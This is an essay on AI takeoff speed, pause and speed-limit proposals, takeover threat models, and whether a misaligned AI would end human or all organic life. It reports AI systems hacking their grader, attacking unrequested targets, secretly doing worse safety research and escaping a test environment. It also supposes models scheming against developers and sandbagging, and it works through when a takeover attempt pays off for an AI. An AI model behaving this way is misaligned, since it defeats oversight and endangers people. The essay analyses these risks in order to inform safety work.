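*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people often confuse the claim that a pause might do more harm than good with the claim that it might help less than it first seems. A three-year pause would still gain a year if faster progress afterward made up two of those years.

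A reader argued in a comment on the same post that the overhang would be large. If chips become four times as good with each generation and Nvidia releases three generations during a three-year pause, a billion dollars will buy 64 times as much computing afterwards. And if the pause limits only the largest training runs, people will keep finding better algorithms on smaller ones.

However, chips would have improved without a pause too. The pause only lets companies use the 64-fold increase all at once instead of gradually. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, limits on training compute lead to rapid progress later only if the limits end suddenly or companies evade them, and only if AI can then largely catch up to where it would have been. A government that raised the limit fourfold each year would spread the same increase over three years. Chip makers might also build fewer chips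 during a pause if AI companies stopped buying them. The danger is therefore greatest when a pause collapses, for example because one country secretly breaks it and the others rush to catch up.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a partial slowdown. AI companies would log what their chips do, and independent auditors would check the published totals. The companies would then move chips from improving AI to serving customers and doing safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting work on AI capabilities to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect the delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

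This plan creates its own overhang, because a company could quickly move the chips back. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so abandoning the 15% limit and returning to that share would give the research about 4.3 times as much compute. By the formula above, progress would then be about 2.4 times as fast. This jump is much smaller than the one a 64-fold increase would cause, but it could come when AI is already more capable. Sandberg had considered a more direct remedy, slowing chip improvement, but asked who would want to do that.

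### An early start in capability

The self-improvement loop could also start while AI is still poor at much ordinary work. The AI Futures Model allows for this by separating a superhuman AI researcher from AI that matches top experts in every field. One of the main disagreements behind the forecasts is whether the first would quickly lead to the second.

Kokotajlo expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than people do, to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates. Tadepalli replies that METR's findings are about automating AI research and provide no evidence on whether faster research would fix these weaknesses. People who expect a shortage of data often accept that AI may become superhuman at AI research, but think other fields will take much longer.

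How hard the takeoff is at human level depends partly on whether AI needs only better algorithms or also data that takes years to collect. Suppose AI is already superhuman at AI research and does it 20 times as fast as before, but becoming good at everything else would have taken ten more years at the old pace. If AI needs only better algorithms, this takes six months. If half of those ten years are data collection that can't be sped up, it takes more than five years, and the takeoff is soft even though AI research was superhuman from the start.

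Most people would find a narrow start harder to notice. Someone whose AI assistant still botches routine office work has little reason to suspect that a similar system is redesigning itself in a company's data centre. Employment figures wouldn't reveal it either. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If that is right, people would have longer to adapt to AI at work, but they might also miss the start of the loop. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point when people can no longer change the outcome from the point when AI is visibly in charge, and the first could come well before the second.

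Inside the company, a narrow start might be easier to detect than a general one. Managers would see AI choosing the experiments and know how many people they still needed to direct it. The audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would let outsiders see some of this too, because a company that automated its research would probably use more of its chips to run its own AI researchers.

Without such disclosures, outsiders can compare the models that companies release. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic, although many people thought its internal models were weaker. Its catching up would be surprising if either rival had a self-improvement loop strong enough to outpace everyone else. But companies don't release their best models immediately, so the gap between their internal systems could widen for months before outsiders saw it.

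## Why would a hard takeoff be more dangerous than a soft one?

A hard takeoff leaves people less time to notice that something is wrong with an AI and put it right. The argument that they would lose control altogether has five premises:

1. The system is misaligned, so it pursues goals that its developers did not intend.
2. It improves too fast for people to learn from milder failures first.
3. It shapes its successors, so its goals outlast it.
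4. Its small lead over everyone else becomes an overwhelming one.
5. It gains from taking power away from people.

Takeoff speed mainly affects people's chance to learn from failures and how far ahead the leader gets. A system that develops slowly could still be misaligned and could still gain from taking power.

### Misaligned goals

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the bleakest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also helped write a free introduction to the same view, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* argues that AI progress won't stop at human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. It predicts human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like today's methods.

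The arguments that a superintelligence would be dangerous do not depend on a hard takeoff. If they are right, a superintelligence that takes thirty years to arrive is as dangerous as one that takes thirty days, unless people use the extra time to learn how to give it the right goals.

Developers can test a model's behavior much more easily than its goals. A model may pass a test because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has learned to do whatever scores well. These two kinds of model can look identical until the second finds a way to score well that its developers would strongly object to.

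Recent models have given some cause for concern. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

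These cases are good evidence that training produces behaviour nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence that it produces a lasting aim that a system would pursue across many tasks and hide from its developers, which a takeover would probably require. Most current models seem fairly nice. In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how relevant that is to the way far more capable systems would treat people.

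AI companies have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control. In a podcast with Reed, the researcher behind Resolution, a new safety nonprofit, said he thinks the plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

### Learning from milder failures

People usually meet weak versions of a dangerous technology first. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord cites cars and guns, which did limited harm while people learned to manage them. If AI made five years of progress in one year, it could skip the failures that would otherwise lead to regulation or better safety methods. Ord doubts that self-improvement will cause an explosion, but he thinks even a temporary acceleration could have this effect.

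The attack on Hugging Face was a warning of this kind, and the response was slow. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, two months after the attack. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a first small speed limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. If AI had been progressing ten times as fast as usual, it would have made more than three years of ordinary progress between the attack and the speed limit.

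*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper that 22 researchers published in September, describes how AI progress could become ten times as fast. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. According to 董's Chinese summary, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, they cite central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI took over all the research and those returns held up, progress could reach the tenfold pace within about a year and a half, and a year's progress would then take about five weeks.

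Olson (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, that the researchers consider such an explosion far from certain, because a shortage of chips, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. But they warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close".

Slow progress doesn't guarantee useful warnings. People have to notice failures and act on them, and an AI that could hide its aims might behave well until it no longer needed to.

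### Passing goals to successors

Ord imagines a future GPT-8 that schemes against its developers while it helps to design GPT-9. GPT-8 could pass its own aims on to GPT-9, and in this way one misaligned system could compromise every later one.

Goals could also change by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each time one model builds the next, there is a 5% chance that the goals go wrong without anyone noticing. After ten generations, the chance of at least one such error is 40%. If inspectors caught half of these errors, it would be 22%. The risk in this example depends on the number of generations, not on how long they take. A faster takeoff makes it worse because people have less time to inspect each model, and a company in a race may skip the inspection.

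However, if developers don't know how to give an AI particular goals, a scheming GPT-8 may not know either, and a successor with different goals would threaten its plans too. It might then deliberately work slowly on AI research, which would slow the takeoff. It would have less reason to do so if it could build the successor from a copy of itself, or if it secretly learned how to give the successor the goals it wanted.

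Models are also much easier to inspect when people can read their reasoning. Today's reasoning models work through problems largely in human language, which Ord considers an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. An AI told to make its successor as efficient as possible might design one that reasons in a form nobody can read. Ord thinks research that produced such a model would be among the most harmful ever conducted, though he notes that companies already seem reluctant to give up readable reasoning.

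### How a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose two companies are progressing at the ordinary pace and one is three months ahead. The leader automates its research and starts to progress ten times as fast. By the time its rival does the same three months later, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old pace. The rival is still three months behind by the calendar, but the gap between their models is now roughly the gap between the models of mid-2024 and those of December 2026.

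A more gradual acceleration gives a similar result. If both companies' pace rises by a constant percentage each month and reaches ten times its old level after 18 months, a three-month lead equals about 25 months of progress at the old pace when the leader reaches that level. At twice the old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, the same lead equals only six months.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. If the leading AI is misaligned, the AI may hold this advantage rather than the company that built it.

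Nobody knows how many months' lead in AI progress would be enough to overpower a rival. A country whose ordinary weapons were thirty months more advanced than a rival's couldn't normally conquer it, especially if the rival had nuclear missiles. A superintelligence would also have to turn its intelligence into practical ability. Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who may have more raw talent than anyone else but lacks experience, contacts and trust. He thinks it might take from six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. Paul Christiano disagrees. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with.

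Other countries might act before they know how a takeoff will turn out. Ord points out that if the United States were about to neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to attack first. A rival might also steal the leader's work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Theft would shrink the lead but put a dangerous system in more hands.

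### What a system would gain from power

An AI system can reach almost any ambitious goal more easily with more money, computers and energy, and it can't reach most goals if somebody switches it off. Misaligned systems with very different goals could therefore have the same reason to seek power.

Whether an AI would attempt a takeover depends on its chance of success. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, cooperating with people is worth 40, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. The AI gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 40%. If it expects its developers to retrain it next month, cooperation might be worth only 5, and a chance above 5% would be enough.

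In a soft takeoff, many AI systems would go through a stage where they might attempt a takeover but would be likely to fail, and people would probably see some of the failures. A hard takeoff could skip this stage, because one generation might have a 2% chance of success and the next a 90% chance.

This premise is false for a system that has modest goals or wants people to continue to have a say in decisions. An AI can also be misaligned in ways that have little to do with power. For instance, a chatbot that flatters its users isn't doing what its developers intended, but it doesn't necessarily want to take control.

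### Christiano's warning

Christiano told Patel in November that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence within the year at maybe one in three if companies don't slow down. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

Together, the two figures imply roughly a 30% chance that a superintelligence built in that time would take over. This is a rough estimate and may be too low, because the 10% allows for the possibility that companies slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies move as fast as they can.

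*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario, which resembles a much larger version of the Hugging Face attack. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the American government.

Christiano hasn't adopted Yudkowsky's theory, since his gradualism always allowed for eventual runaway growth. Constantin reports that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems within about a month, along with METR's findings, helped change his view. That is good evidence of rapid progress in AI research and mathematics. It is much weaker evidence of whether a system would want to take over or could defeat a government, so those parts of the 10% rest on his judgement.

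### Objections

A hard takeoff might be safe if the AI were aligned, and people would get its benefits sooner. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, don't think alignment would be enough. In a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Their point is about control rather than harm, since an aligned superintelligence might look after people very well but leave them few decisions to make.

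An AI can also be loyal to someone who shouldn't have that much power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a scenario with a century of technological progress in a few years, and warns of new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, and a rapid series of decisions that would be hard to reverse. After the discovery of nuclear fission, governments took almost thirty years to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. If a century of progress took five years, they would have 18 months to agree on a similar treaty for a new weapon.

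A second objection is that if one AI system tried to seize power, others of similar ability could expose or resist it. This is more plausible in a soft takeoff, where a three-month lead stays small. It also depends on the systems not cooperating against people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together closely, but they all belonged to one company, so they are poor evidence about how rival companies' systems would behave. Even a stable balance between AI systems could leave people with little influence.

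Alignment research may speed up too. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Christiano says the hope is that AI systems will solve alignment during the intelligence explosion.

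But if safety research is behind, it has to speed up more than the rest of AI research. Suppose that, at the old pace, dangerous AI is five years away and a solution to alignment is ten years away. If both kinds of research become ten times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in six months and the solution in a year, which is still too late. For the solution to arrive in time, alignment research would have to become more than twenty times as fast.

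Ord worries that AI will help more with capabilities than with safety. One reason to expect this is that a computer can check whether a new model scores higher on a test, but not whether the model is honest. Also, a company relying on a model like the one that did worse work on safety research might think its safety work was keeping up when it wasn't. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models this "oversight race" numerically, but only as a proof of concept, so nobody can yet say with much confidence whether safety or capabilities is ahead.

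### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control without a hard takeoff or an AI rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this might happen. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, this need weakens and people lose much of their bargaining power.

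A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Those companies can use their wealth to influence the law, and AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment can influence what people ask for. This can happen without anyone choosing it, because a company that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that waits for human managers, and countries face the same pressure.

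Christiano made a related argument in an earlier essay, "What failure looks like". In one of its two scenarios, society uses AI to pursue things that are easy to measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and gradually loses the ability to pursue anything else.

A slow loss of control should be easier to prevent, since people would keep their votes and property for years and could use AI to defend their interests. But it is harder to recognise, because the early steps look like ordinary automation. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, even if AI improves itself quickly.

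A hard takeoff is more dangerous mainly because mistakes are harder to correct. People might still lose control of AI during a soft takeoff lasting thirty years, and they might keep control through a hard one if the AI were aligned and its owners accountable.

### Proposals to slow the loop

By late 2026, many people inside the AI companies wanted the ability to slow AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of leading companies signed a letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

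Economic theory offers some support for a speed limit. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up and by waiting, and proves that a cap on its rate of progress, adjusted over time, gives the best worst-case guarantee. A regulator could use this result only if it could measure the rate of progress and enforce the cap.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes laws that would include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much better model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

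A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of models. If each model has to wait 90 days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, however fast training becomes. A 14-day wait allows up to 26. That shorter wait makes little difference while training takes months, but it would matter more if training took days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight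 underestimate. The delays are short partly because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After the second essay, Häggström raised the proposed speed to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

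How much such delays help depends on how much time alignment needs. Amodei believes even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, and he says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement.

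In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than on how fast it improves. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the proposed measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, does not consider movable limits to be limits.

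A limit on AI capability could work at any speed, as long as someone measures each model before it passes the limit. But faster progress gives people less notice. If the next limit is two years away at the ordinary pace, a company progressing ten times as fast will reach it in about ten weeks. By then, it would have to either show that its safeguards work or stop.

Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He thinks this would take at least several months and possibly a year, and admits that few people share his view. He reasons that a company may discover in the middle of a fast takeoff that it has to stop, and that stopping would achieve little if a rival could steal its methods and carry on.

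Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided there was a compelling case for lifting it. He is undecided about whether the limit should apply to AI's abilities, each year's gains, or the computing power that AI uses for AI research. He thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to a moratorium and find ways to verify it. During the Cold War, the superpowers sawed bombers in half and left them on the runway so that the other side's spy planes could confirm they had been destroyed. But Ord's optimism depends on gradual progress, in which increasingly capable systems frighten both governments before it is too late. In a hard takeoff, they might have only a few months to negotiate.

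## Would it kill all organic life, or only end human control?

An AI that took control of the world might leave people alive, and one that killed every human might leave most other species alone. Each of the following outcomes requires something more than the one before it:

| Outcome | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Humans lose control | AI systems seize or inherit the decisions that shape the future |
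| Humans die out | The AI kills everyone, including people in remote places, or ruins the conditions they need |
| Complex life dies out | Plants, animals and fungi lose the light, air, water or temperatures they need, on land and in the sea |
| Earth is sterilised | Heat, or something equally thorough, reaches microbes on the sea floor and kilometres underground |

The order isn't strict. An AI could wreck the natural environment but keep some people alive in shelters, so most complex life might disappear while humans survived. A method that causes one outcome may also do nothing to cause the next, as with a disease that killed every human but left the forests standing.

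Anyone who expects AI to end all organic life therefore has to explain why it would go so far. It might use living things as raw material, or destroy them as a by-product of its industry. Some writers also think self-maintaining machines would evolve in ways that made Earth unlivable, whatever goals they started with.

### Living things as raw material

*But why would the AI kill us?*, by Soares, quotes Yudkowsky's summary of the first argument, that an AI could kill people without feeling anything towards them, because their bodies contain atoms that it "can use for something else". Soares argues that an AI with no concern for life would use any resource that yields more than it takes to collect. It could take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, so the Sun's much larger supply would not protect life on Earth. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square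 metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

All living things together contain only about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release roughly 2×10²² joules, which is as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in about two days. The world's fossil fuels contain at least 13 times as much carbon. Harvesting the biosphere would give an AI a very small head start, which might be reason enough if it didn't care about anything living there. But by Soares's own test, it would leave many microbes alone, because digging them out of solid rock would take more energy than they contain.

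Soares also gives a reason an AI might kill people in particular. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Killing people could be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman replied in the comments that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use only a tiny share of such an AI's resources. In either case, this reason doesn't apply to other organisms, such as whales or bacteria, because they couldn't build a rival.

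### Waste heat

An AI could also end life as a side effect of its activities. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested in their 2025 book that its industry might make the planet too hot for life.

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. People now use about 2×10¹³ watts, while Earth absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Energy use would have to grow 6,000-fold for its heat to equal that sunlight, which would take almost 300 years at 3% growth a year, or about 13 years if energy use doubled every year.

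The planet would warm until it radiated as much heat as it received. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so if the greenhouse effect keeps the same strength:

> warming = 288 × [(1 + industrial heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^¼ − 1]

The 288 is Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin, about 15°C.

| Doublings of energy use | Years at 3% growth | Industrial heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
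|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 141 | 1% | 0.8°C |
| 8 | 188 | 4% | 3°C |
| 10 | 235 | 17% | 12°C |
| 12.6 | 294 | 100% | 54°C |

Once the two were equal, the average surface temperature would be about 69°C. No person, tree or fish could survive at that temperature, though some microbes could.

The true warming would probably be much greater. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and on standard estimates a warm, wet atmosphere can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre. Earth already absorbs about 235 from the sun. Industrial heat would exceed the difference after fewer than 11 doublings, and the planet would then keep warming until the oceans boiled, which climate scientists call a runaway greenhouse effect.

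Most of the warming comes in the last few doublings. If energy use doubled every year, industrial heat would cause less than 1°C of warming in year 6 and about 12°C in year 10. An AI that wanted to keep the planet habitable would have to plan ahead, because moving heavy industry takes years.

Growth in energy use would heat the planet in the same way if people were in charge. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts the thermodynamic limit to economic growth less than 400 years away. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* assumes that energy use grows tenfold each century, which would bring temperatures to boiling in about 400 years. People would have centuries to notice the problem at ordinary growth rates, but an AI economy might reach the same point within a couple of decades.

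### How fast industry could double

The 13-year figure assumes that industry doubles every year, whereas world output currently takes about 23 years to double. In *The industrial explosion*, the Forethought article that popularised the term, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argued that growth could become this fast once robots build the factories that make more robots. There would then be no shortage of workers, and growth would be limited only by how quickly machines can reproduce themselves.

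In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder tested this idea with American government data on what 398 industries buy from one another. Binder assumed that robots and computers replace all workers but that production methods otherwise stay the same. If the economy reinvested everything it made, it could double in nine months to 1.2 years. That estimate allows for construction delays, more difficult mining and the cost of the robots. If people consumed part of the output, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years.

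At those doubling times, industrial heat would match sunlight after 9 to 28 years. That period would start only once the economy had rebuilt itself around mines, metal works and machinery, which Binder expects to take several more years. A software explosion could finish much sooner, so a hard takeoff could end a decade or more before the heat became lethal.

These figures describe what factories could do if someone ran them for maximum growth. The person who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on an online forum objected that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is. Others think growth could be even faster. One reader of *The industrial explosion* asked why the doubling times of living things should limit growth, since a superintelligence might design something that reproduces faster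 than anything that has evolved.

### Where the energy comes from

Waste heat warms the planet only if the energy would not have heated it anyway. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel release stored energy, but a solar panel in a field uses sunlight that the ground would mostly have absorbed. The panel adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the ground it covers.

Solar power would therefore not come close to boiling the oceans, but it could still be very destructive. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder designs solar panels to last one year instead of 25, so they need very little material. If energy were the only constraint, such a system could double every ten days to a month. Covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6×10¹⁵ watts, more than 300 times what people use now. Reaching that level would take between eight and nine doublings, so it could happen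 in less than a year at that rate, or in about nine years if the rest of the economy could only double annually.

If solar panels covered all land, plants there would get almost no light, and the animals that depend on them would starve. Whales, deep-sea fish and most microbes could survive. Covering the land is a more plausible threat to complex life than boiling the oceans, because it needs much less energy and no reactors. But an AI would need a reason to cover even the last few percent of the land, where some plants and animals could otherwise survive.

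To go further, an AI would need nuclear power or energy beamed down from space. Binder considers fission plants too slow to build for sustained rapid growth, and fusion speculative. If the energy came from space, it might make more sense to put the factories there too, where their heat wouldn't warm Earth. Blocking some sunlight could also keep Earth cool, but if industrial heat equalled the sunlight Earth absorbs, keeping the temperature steady would mean blocking all sunlight.

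An AI with time to spare could avoid most of the damage by limiting industry on Earth and expanding elsewhere. Several AI systems competing for power might not do this, because the first factories will be on Earth and any system that paused to move them would risk falling behind the others.

### What it would take to sterilise Earth

Microbes are much harder to kill than people. In *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) examined what it would take to kill tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive a vacuum, enormous doses of radiation and, for a few minutes, temperatures of 150°C. An asteroid impact that darkened the sky would not kill those living near volcanic vents on the sea floor. Radiation strong enough to kill them there would first boil the water above them. They concluded that sterilising Earth would require heating the entire ocean.

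Warming all the seawater by 100°C takes about 5.6×10²⁶ joules. An asteroid could supply that only if it weighed over 1.7×10¹⁸ kilograms, and astronomers know of just 19 that large, besides a few dwarf planets. Sloan and colleagues estimate that a runaway greenhouse effect might cut the energy needed from other sources by a factor of about a hundred, because sunlight would supply the rest.

If industry produced heat as fast as Earth absorbs it from sunlight, and none escaped into space, it would take about 150 years to supply 5.6×10²⁶ joules and roughly a thousand years to boil the oceans dry. If industry kept doubling every year, its total heat would pass 5.6×10²⁶ joules after about 19 years, although much of it would escape. Heat needs something like 30,000 years to penetrate one kilometre of rock, so microbes deep underground could outlast the oceans by a long time.

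Scharf (2017), in *Are Tardigrades Really That Tough?*, asked whether life's chances of survival can be judged so simply from these animals. They are a particularly poor guide to slow heating, since surviving a few minutes at 150°C is very different from living through a century at 100°C. Some microbes can grow at 122°C, so they are probably a more relevant test of whether life could survive the heat from an AI's industry.

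Soares describes another way an AI could end life, in which it surrounds the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere) and Earth freezes. If the collectors were closer to the Sun than Earth is, Earth might stay warm from their infrared waste heat but become too dark for plants. In both cases nearly all complex life would die. But Sloan and colleagues think life around volcanic vents could continue for billions of years on a planet with no star.

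The surest way to kill everything is to take the planet apart, as in the story Yudkowsky heard from Minsky. Overcoming Earth's gravity would take about 2.5×10³² joules. Supplying that energy would take 66 million years at 1.2×10¹⁷ watts, or about a week with the Sun's whole output. So an AI could dismantle Earth quickly only if it already controlled most of the Sun's energy. By then, Earth would add little to its resources. According to *On eating the sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and Earth weighs only about three-millionths as much as the Sun.

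### Would it bother to spare Earth?

Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted to leave it alone could do so and still have almost all of the Sun's energy. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources, mostly by letting it expand faster. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year.

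Even a very weak preference for sparing humans is enough when doing so takes such a small share of an AI's resources. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most people would spend much more on almost anything, including the treatment of fictional characters. Training on human writing could easily leave an AI with a slight concern for the civilisation that made it. He didn't see how anyone could be confident that an AI wouldn't care at all.

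An AI might also spare people for practical reasons. Shulman mentioned their possible value for trade and science, and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might react if it killed them. Other species could have scientific value too, since each is the product of billions of years of evolution. But once the AI has recorded every genome and learned what it can from watching the ecosystems, it may no longer need the organisms.

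Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replied that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so. He compared Earth's share of the sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion then owned by the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he would do it only if he wanted to. If an AI did want people to live, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

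Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could pay an AI for their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this assumes that both go on existing. When cars replaced horses, many owners found that a horse's work was no longer worth its hay. Likewise, an AI might gain more by using Earth's sunlight directly than by trading it for anything people could make with it.

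An AI with modest goals might need only the energy from a single solar panel, but Yudkowsky thinks its developers would probably consider it a failure and build another. Companies train AI to solve hard problems, which rewards persistence. He gives the example of OpenAI's o1. During a security test, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found another weakness in the test system, started a new copy of the target and got the answer from that.

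Readers of the essay pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, over a million times $77, so someone who predicted that he would spare a little for strangers would have been right. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he gives to causes he chose and that you aren't one of them. Another reader suggested that sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources and would show any others it might meet in space that it doesn't betray those who helped it. This would give the AI a reason to spare us only if it expected to meet others and thought they would care.

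Yudkowsky set out to refute the claim that space is so big that even a completely indifferent AI would leave Earth alone, and his essay succeeds. It doesn't address Christiano's argument that complete indifference is unlikely. Soares says that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Even if AIs commonly cared a little about humans, that might not help much. An AI that compares Earth with everything else it could do with the same resources will sacrifice Earth whenever something else is worth more to it, even if saving Earth would take only a tiny share of its resources. An AI that instead sets aside a billionth of its resources for each minor concern will save Earth. People seem to reason in both ways. An AI could also care about a distorted version of humanity, and might replace people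 with something it finds more appealing or keep them as pets.

### Estimates of how many people would die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI took over. He expects about half of all people to die on average, and gives a 25% chance that everyone dies within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

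He divides the risk of extinction by cause:

- **Industrial expansion, 15%.** The AI's industry makes Earth unlivable, for example by boiling the oceans, and the AI doesn't care enough to keep people alive.
- **The takeover itself, 5%.** Killing people makes the takeover easier or helps the AI to stay in power.
- **A wish to harm people, 4%.** Humans feature heavily in training, so the AI may have definite preferences about them, and these may be bad ones.

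The first figure depends mostly on whether the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that it does, either because it cares or because somebody else will reward it. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, since the AI might be too impatient to wait a month, be racing against other AIs, or never get round to something so unimportant to it. Together, these figures imply about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and saves people from the AI's industry.

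One reader of Redwood Research's notes agreed with the reasoning but put the chance of slight caring at no more than 10–15%. With that figure, the 70% falls to about 10%, and extinction becomes the likely result of a takeover. Nobody has strong evidence for either estimate. Current models are trained on human writing and trained to help people, which favours Greenblatt's higher figure, but the training of an AI that took over would have failed in an important way.

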